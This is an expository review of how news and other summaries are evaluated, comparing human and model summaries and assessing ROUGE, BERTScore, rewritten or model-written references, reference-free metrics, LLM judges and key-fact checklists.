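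The nine models were open and had at most 13 billion parameters. They made basic mistakes, copying the start of the article, stopping mid-sentence or repeating the same sentence more than ten times. Touileb and colleagues chose open models so that others could reproduce the results, and acknowledged that stronger commercial models might do better. The 95% win rate shows that the volunteers could recognise a competent summary, but not how the journalists would fare against a model such as GPT-5.4.

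*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) reports that language models often focus on different events in a news article from those that human writers emphasise, and treats this as a sign that models struggle to identify the main story. The difference alone doesn't prove that. Touileb and colleagues found that their three journalists also emphasised different aspects of the same article, which the researchers had deliberately allowed because they believed that no single summary is the correct one. A score that penalises every departure from one writer's choice of events has the same weakness as ROUGE.

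A test by journalists in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* also has this weakness. It used records of local government meetings, which reporters often have to summarise, rather than news articles. Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* reports that the tools, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote short summaries with almost no hallucinations. In long summaries of around 500 words, however, they included only about half of the facts in the human versions, a gap large enough that a reporter could easily miss a story. But the count excludes any important facts that a tool included and the human left out. The people also took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the tools took about a minute.

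The largest study of news summaries as people now encounter them is an audit that included no human-written summaries. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries that the tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet wrote of articles from 15 US outlets. They used a language model to check each sentence against its article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% could not be verified from it. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%.

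In the 90 summaries Xia and colleagues examined more closely, most problems came from imprecise wording or from extra background that the tool had added. Models now add context to news as people do, so the strict rule about outside knowledge counts against both. The contradictions are more worrying. These summaries averaged almost ten sentences, so if contradictions were spread at random, about one summary in five would contain at least one. Nobody has checked human summaries of these articles in the same way, so a human editor might do better or worse.

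Readers may accept such errors for convenience. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research on people who get news from chatbots and automatic summaries. They seemed to prefer these to clicking on individual stories, even though they knew the answers were imperfect. Their preference for a quick answer over a full article doesn't show whether they would choose a model's summary over a journalist's.

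### Newer tests in other genres

Ordinary readers sometimes still prefer the model's summary outside news. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 195 of 275 people preferred GPT-4's summary of a medical consultation to a clinician's. The preference held regardless of which summary they believed was the model's. But everyone saw the same two summaries, so the result may not generalize to other summaries by GPT-4 or clinicians.

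Studies of popular science writing have produced mixed results. In *LLM-Collaboration on Automatic Science Journalism for the General Audience* (2024), raters scored articles by a group of cooperating language models above human-written plain-language summaries. In one set of ratings, the models' articles led by 3.95 to 2.95 for readability and 3.60 to 2.90 for how well they conveyed information. In the SciNews part of the 2026 test, however, raters found the human texts more informative than those of much stronger models. Genre alone can't explain the different results, because it was nearly the same in both studies. The human texts did differ, as the 2024 study used plain-language summaries of papers, while SciNews uses full news articles written for the public.

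Liu and colleagues collected their models' summaries between March and May 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. No published test appears to have asked journalists or ordinary readers to compare these newer models' summaries of single news articles with careful summaries by professional writers. The closest evidence for news is still the set of 24 multi-article stories from 2026, for which qualified Prolific workers, not journalists, wrote the human summaries.

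## Can reference-based metrics be repaired, and what can replace them?

Researchers still score most summaries by their similarity to a reference. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. The proposed repairs keep these metrics and change the references by adding more, rewording them or having a language model write new ones. The proposed replacements score a summary against its article or use a language model to judge it.

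### How similar are two human summaries?

Each of SummEval's 100 articles has eleven human summaries: the original CNN/DM reference and ten that crowd workers wrote later. *References Matter* scored each summary against the other ten, and the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 points. On a typical article, ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points across the human summaries, but less than 20 points across the summaries from 20 systems. A low ROUGE score is therefore normal for a human-written summary.

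The choice of reference also affects how systems rank. The researchers drew one human summary per article at random, ranked SummEval's 16 older systems against those summaries, and repeated this 100 times. The average Kendall's tau between two ROUGE-1 rankings was 0.48, which means a new draw reversed the order of about a quarter of the system pairs. Rankings were more stable with BERTScore (0.68), METEOR (0.78) and BLEURT (0.79), a language model trained on human ratings.

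A metric's system rankings can stay the same when the references change and still be inaccurate. Ranking systems by the length of their summaries, for example, would give the same order whatever the references. With one reference, BLEURT's scores for individual SummEval summaries agreed less with the experts' ratings than ROUGE's did.

The researchers also treated CNN/DM's original references as one more system and scored them against the ten newer summaries. With one exception, the word-matching metrics ranked the originals below every real system. When the newer summaries are the standard, ROUGE scores broadly match the judgments of the raters who had marked the originals down.

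### Adding human references

When an article has several references, a metric can score a summary against each one and use either the highest score or the average. The highest score gives credit for resembling any one writer, while the average favours content and wording that several writers share. On SummEval, when ROUGE used the highest score, it needed five to ten references per article to give rankings as steady as BERTScore's with one. With averaging, ROUGE-L passed BERTScore with more than three references.

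But good references are expensive. The freelance writers in the 2023 comparison earned $4 per summary, and at that rate ten references for each of CNN/DM's 11,487 test articles would cost about $460,000.

Extra references also brought the metrics closer to the human ratings on SummEval, but the systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. To test newer models, *References Matter* used GUMSum, a collection of documents from 12 genres with five human summaries each. Four language models each wrote a one-sentence summary of 48 of these documents. Three master's students in computational linguistics then rated all nine summaries of each document, without knowing who or what had written them.

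| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| Human writers | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

The percentages for human writers are per summary. With nine summaries to choose from, random choice would give each one 11%.

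The paper reports that the models' summaries typically scored higher than the human ones, but the table only weakly supports this. In 16 comparisons between a model and the human average, the model scored higher in nine, lower in six and the same in one. On average, the models scored higher on coherence and fluency and the human writers scored higher on consistency and relevance, but every average difference was 0.1 points or less. In 2026, trained raters found the same split between style and content.

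Adding references did not improve the metrics' correlation with these ratings, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Extra references may still help in evaluating language models' output. The four models' ratings were close together, which left little difference for a metric to detect, and GUMSum has five references per document, compared with eleven in SummEval.

The researchers did not calculate a system-level correlation for GUMSum because four systems are too few. Their published scores show how misleading one could be. With all five references, ROUGE-1 ranks the models GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen, Llama. This ranking matches the students' order for consistency (a tau of 1), but its tau is −1/3 with their order for coherence and zero with their orders for the other two criteria. A random order of four systems would give a tau of −1/3 or lower more than a third of the time.

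### Rewording the reference

If good human references cost too much, a language model can reword the existing one. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to reword each reference in ten ways, such as changing the order of the sentences, using synonyms or writing less formally. Counting the original, this gave them eleven texts with roughly the same meaning. They scored a system's output against all eleven and kept the highest score.

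On SummEval, the method improved the correlation with human ratings for nearly every combination of metric and quality, including for a ChatGPT judge that compared summaries with the reference. The paper gives exact figures only for translation, where the method raised the share of system pairs ordered correctly by an average of three percentage points across six metrics, and from 71.5% to 77.7% for BLEU.

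When Tang and colleagues averaged the scores for individual Chinese-to-English translations instead of taking the highest, the correlation with human ratings fell below its level with a single reference. A good translation needs to match only one acceptable wording, and averaging penalises it for differing from the rest. Ten rewordings generated from ten different instructions worked better than ten from any single instruction.

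Rewording the reference solves only part of the problem, as the bridge example from the first section shows. The reference was "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks." Suppose a model rewords it as "Officials shut the ageing bridge when inspectors discovered cracks." The accurate paraphrase, "Officials shut the ageing crossing when inspectors spotted fractures", now shares six of its nine words with a reference, and its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.11 to 0.67. But the false summary, in which the council *opened* the bridge, still scores 0.90, because taking the highest score across references can raise a summary's score but never lower it.

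Rewording also keeps the original reference's choice of facts. If a CNN/DM reference omits the main point or advertises another story, its rewordings will probably do the same. Because SummEval's systems predate GPT-3, the gain on news summaries doesn't show that the method would have corrected the ranking of GPT-3 and BRIO.

### Having a model write the reference

A model can instead write a new reference from the article, which also changes which facts are included. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen1.5-72B and Llama-2-70B each for a two-sentence summary. They recalculated the correlations between metrics and human ratings for the systems in SummEval and in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. The table gives system-level tau. The CNN/DM and XSum columns use the ratings from the second study, and the last column averages over all three sets of ratings.

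| Metric | References | Relevance, CNN/DM | Relevance, XSum | Relevance, SummEval | Coherence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Original | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | Qwen | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | Llama 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | Original | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | Qwen | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

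Relevance improved in every case, and coherence changed little on average. The most convincing gain is BERTScore's on SummEval. Most of the systems rated in the other study were prompted language models, which may write like Qwen and Llama 2, so a shared style could have raised those correlations. SummEval's systems are older, and most of them learned from CNN/DM's references, so the gain there more likely came from the new references containing better-chosen facts. ROUGE-L gained much less on the same summaries, perhaps because it still depended on exact words.

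Using a model's summary as the reference is circular, because that model gets a perfect score by definition and every other system loses marks for differing from it. Related models may benefit too. Xu and colleagues were comparing small models, some from the Qwen and Llama families, so they averaged the scores from both sets of references. This reduces the advantage of belonging to one family, but not of sharing a style common to both. *References Matter* found that summaries by different language models vary much less than summaries by different people, so a second model adds less variety than a second writer would.

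Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, provide the clearest evidence that good references don't solve the problem by themselves. They trained copies of BART on GPT-4's output in two ways. One copy learned to reproduce GPT-4's summaries of CNN/DM articles. The other started from a version trained on GPT-3.5's summaries and learned from GPT-4's rankings of several candidate summaries, using the training method behind BRIO. These are their ROUGE-1 scores, with other systems for comparison:

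| System | Against GPT-4's summaries | Against GPT-3.5's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.4 | 100 |
| BART, trained to reproduce GPT-4's summaries | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| BART, trained on GPT-4's rankings | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DM's references | 50.8 | 50.5 |

With GPT-4's summaries as references, the copy trained to reproduce them scored 4.6 ROUGE points higher than the copy trained on rankings. The researchers then compared the two copies' summaries of 50 articles themselves. Counting ties for both, they preferred the copy trained on rankings 39 times and the other copy 17 times. ROUGE therefore ranked the two copies in the wrong order, even though its references were far better than CNN's bullet points.

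This comparison is better controlled than the one between GPT-3 and BRIO, because both systems are versions of BART. With GPT-3.5's summaries as references, the two systems ranked in the correct order, but only 0.7 points apart.

With GPT-4's summaries as references, ROUGE also gave GPT-3.5 almost the same score as the copy that reproduced those summaries, but the researchers preferred GPT-3.5 by 35 to 18. Although they rated their own systems and often disagreed with one another, both margins are too wide to be likely by chance.

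### Dropping the reference

Reference-free metrics avoid the cost of references, though they had also misjudged GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the weakness is inherent. Such a metric, M, needs only an article x and a summary y, so one can search for the summary that it scores highest:

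$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y} M(x,y)$$

This search needs no human reference, so a summariser can run it on any new article. In this sense the metric is itself a summariser, and a high score means that a system's output is close to the summary the search would produce.

They tested this with QuestEval, one of the question-answering metrics from the GPT-3 study. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence from the article raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries scored higher than every system in SummEval and REALSumm, but on REALSumm they were among the worst by ROUGE-2.

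They then used these summaries as references for QAEval. The systems' QAEval scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.88 with their original QuestEval scores, so using QuestEval was roughly equivalent to comparing each system's summaries with a hidden, machine-made reference. QuestEval can therefore penalise improvements, as a metric that relies on a poor human reference can.

Some of Deutsch and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their argument. Nearly all the systems had better QuestEval scores than the human references, which they treat as a bias against human writing. But these were CNN/DM's scraped references, which SummEval's experts also rated below most systems. Deutsch and colleagues also had no human ratings of the summaries they built, so they used ROUGE and other reference-based metrics to show that the summaries were poor.

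Their translation examples are more persuasive. In one, the German sentence means that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The metric Prism-src gave a better score to a translation that said he had "one powerful cat", because the German word for "hangover" also means "cat".

They recommend collecting human references to measure progress and using reference-free metrics only to diagnose particular problems. They accept that evaluating some qualities, such as whether an article supports a summary, doesn't require a reference.

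### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to score or rank summaries. In the *References Matter* survey, most papers that used an LLM judge gave it no references, so the argument about reference-free metrics applies to these judges too. For example, after Liu and colleagues (2023) trained BART on GPT-3.5's rankings, GPT-3.5 as judge preferred BART's summaries to its own.

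Judges may also favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and with the human references. All three favoured their own summaries, and the preference was strongest when they compared them with the human references.

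The models' preference for their own summaries over the references isn't clear evidence of bias, because human raters also disliked many of the references. The comparisons between models are better evidence. If two unbiased judges compare the same summaries, their average confidence scores for their own summaries should add up to about 1, but the total was higher for every pair of models.

The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the versions that were better at this favoured their own summaries more. When the researchers showed the judges XSum summaries with the model names swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. Labels had no clear effect on CNN/DM.

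Models don't always favour their own summaries when acting as judges. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other judges did, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. Excluding models' judgements of their own work, as Liu and colleagues did in 2026, removes direct self-preference but not any preference for the work of similar models.

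*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examined that wider preference in over 94,000 judgements of human and model summaries, drawn from CNN/DM and a set of how-to articles. All but one of the judges chose the model's summary more often as the word overlap between the two summaries fell. This could be a bias against human style, but on CNN/DM the overlap may also be low because the reference is poor, in which case a good judge would be right to choose the model's summary. In the 2026 comparison, where most of the human summaries were much better, the model judges preferred them, so any bias against human writing is not strong enough to outweigh a clear difference in quality.

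A model judge's choice can also depend on the order in which it sees the summaries. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, where the competing summaries were often close in quality, GPT-4 changed its choice in 51% of pairs and picked the second summary 74% of the time. Averaging over both orders stops a system from benefiting from its position, but a choice that changes with the order is weak evidence of quality.

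*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested LLM judges on SummEval with five-point scales that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7, and found that the choice of range biased their scores.

### How well do judges agree with people?

The results depend on how different the systems are. *CourtPressGER* (2025) compared ten model set-ups that turned German court decisions into press releases. The model judge's ranking of the set-ups very closely matched the human ranking (tau = 0.82), but the human evaluation was small, and court decisions are very different from news articles.

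The test by Liu and colleagues in 2023 was harder because it compared GPT-3.5 with BART models trained to summarise like GPT-4. The researchers voted on overall quality as experts and measured how closely GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed with their majority vote, on a scale where 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.105 when it explained its reasoning before ranking the summaries, and −0.019 with another method, G-Eval. A single crowd worker scored 0.062, and the majority of three workers scored 0.166.

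GPT-4 was therefore about as useful as one or two crowd workers, if the researchers chose the right method. But the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.044, so no judge could have matched them closely. When summaries are this similar, much of the apparent error may be a real difference in taste.

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, tested both judges and reference-based metrics. GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM summarized 100 articles from each of CNN/DM, XSum and Newsroom, and human raters ranked the summaries. The raters answered four questions: which summary they preferred overall, which they preferred for monitoring world events, which best captured the main details, and which had the fewest unnecessary details. Three pairs of systems, three datasets and four questions make 36 comparisons. The table shows how often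 each method picked the raters' winner.

| Method | Uses the dataset's reference? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 78% |
| GPT-4, with the raters' instructions | No | 78% |
| BERTScore | Yes | 56% |
| G-Eval | No | 44% |

ROUGE-1 did as well as GPT-4, even with scraped references and prompted models. This is important evidence against the view that ROUGE always fails on language models' summaries, but the study compared only three systems, so the 36 comparisons reuse the same summaries many times. The paper states that all four methods beat chance, but G-Eval picked the winner less than 50% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

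The raters' preferences also depended on the question. On CNN/DM, they preferred StableLM's summary to GPT-4's only 21% of the time overall, but at least 69% of the time when asked about the main details. ROUGE gives the same scores whichever question is asked, so its ranking of the two systems must be wrong for one of them. A judge can at least take the question into account.

Many tests of LLM judges still use SummEval, including *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which compares 17 judges with SummEval's human raters. Doing well on SummEval shows only that a judge can rank systems older than GPT-3. None of these studies appears to have run the same judge on recent news summaries with and without a carefully written reference, so it is unclear how much a good reference would help.

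### Checking a list of facts

Researchers can also keep a fixed standard for content without using a reference summary. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used a list of key facts from the source text. GPT-4 proposed the facts, three other models helped remove doubtful ones, and three crowd workers checked whether each remaining fact was correct and important. This left 2,509 facts for 225 texts from nine fields, including news.

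Workers then matched the facts to the sentences of each summary, which gives two scores:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{key facts in the summary}}{\text{all key facts}}\qquad \text{conciseness}=\frac{\text{sentences with a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Completeness resembles the content-unit score in RoSE and doesn't depend on wording, but its facts come from the article, so a poor reference can't distort it. Conciseness penalises padding, though a long sentence counts in full if it contains even one key fact. A separate check measures the share of sentences without factual errors.

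The list still reflects somebody's idea of what matters. The workers could reject proposed facts, and rejected about 6%, but their task did not include adding facts that the models had missed. GPT-4 was also one of the nine summarisers in the study, so its summaries may have contained the facts that it selects as important. Having an editor write the list would avoid this but would cost more. Lee and colleagues also found that automatic methods were worse at judging conciseness than accuracy or completeness, so an automatic judge may be least reliable at spotting unnecessary sentences.

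### What similarity still measures

A similarity score is a valid measure when the goal is closeness to the reference. For example, a newspaper that wants summaries in its house style can compare a model's output with summaries its editors have approved. The score then measures how closely the output matches the style and content the newspaper has already chosen, rather than quality in general.

Strict instructions also make the choice of reference matter less. In the DUC 2004 data, human writers had at most 75 characters to summarize each news story. *References Matter* ranked four language models on these stories and found that changing the reference hardly affected the ROUGE-1 ranking, with an average tau of 0.99 compared with 0.53 on GUMSum. The short limit is one likely reason, but the DUC data also had ten times as many documents and larger gaps between the models' scores, which also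 make a ranking more stable. Nobody rated these summaries, so the stable ranking could still be wrong about their quality.

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, measured the similarity between models' and scientists' summaries of research papers. The 35,626 human summaries came from review articles whose authors had added a sentence or so about important papers in the bibliography. Five open models summarised the papers' abstracts, with five examples and a target length in the prompt. Where several scientists had summarised the same paper, Lyu and Ke also compared the human summaries with one another. Scores are in points, and higher means closer to the human summaries.

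| Summaries by | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | METEOR | MoverScore | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 27.3 | 21.6 | 88.2 | 21.6 | 56.4 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 88.2 | 22.2 | 56.6 | 29 |
| Llama 4 | 24.6 | 18.7 | 87.7 | 20.9 | 55.9 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 17.0 | 87.2 | 24.9 | 55.6 | 60 |
| Qwen3 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 87.0 | 21.3 | 55.8 | 153 |
| gpt-oss | 22.3 | 15.5 | 85.9 | 22.6 | 54.9 | 62 |

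The scientists' summaries were closest to one another on ROUGE and, by a tiny margin, on BERTScore. They also led on BLEU, but some models beat them on METEOR and MoverScore. METEOR weights recall most heavily, which may explain why DeepSeek-R1, whose summaries were more than twice as long as the scientists', scored highest on it. Gemma 3, the only model that stayed near the requested length, came closest to the scientists on ROUGE and BERTScore.

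These scores are reasonable evidence that most of the models didn't write like the scientists, and that length was part of the difference. They don't show whose summaries were better. Differences in how people and models write may not fully explain the gap in similarity, because the scientists may have read the whole paper while the models saw only the abstract, and the human comparison covers only papers with more than one summary.
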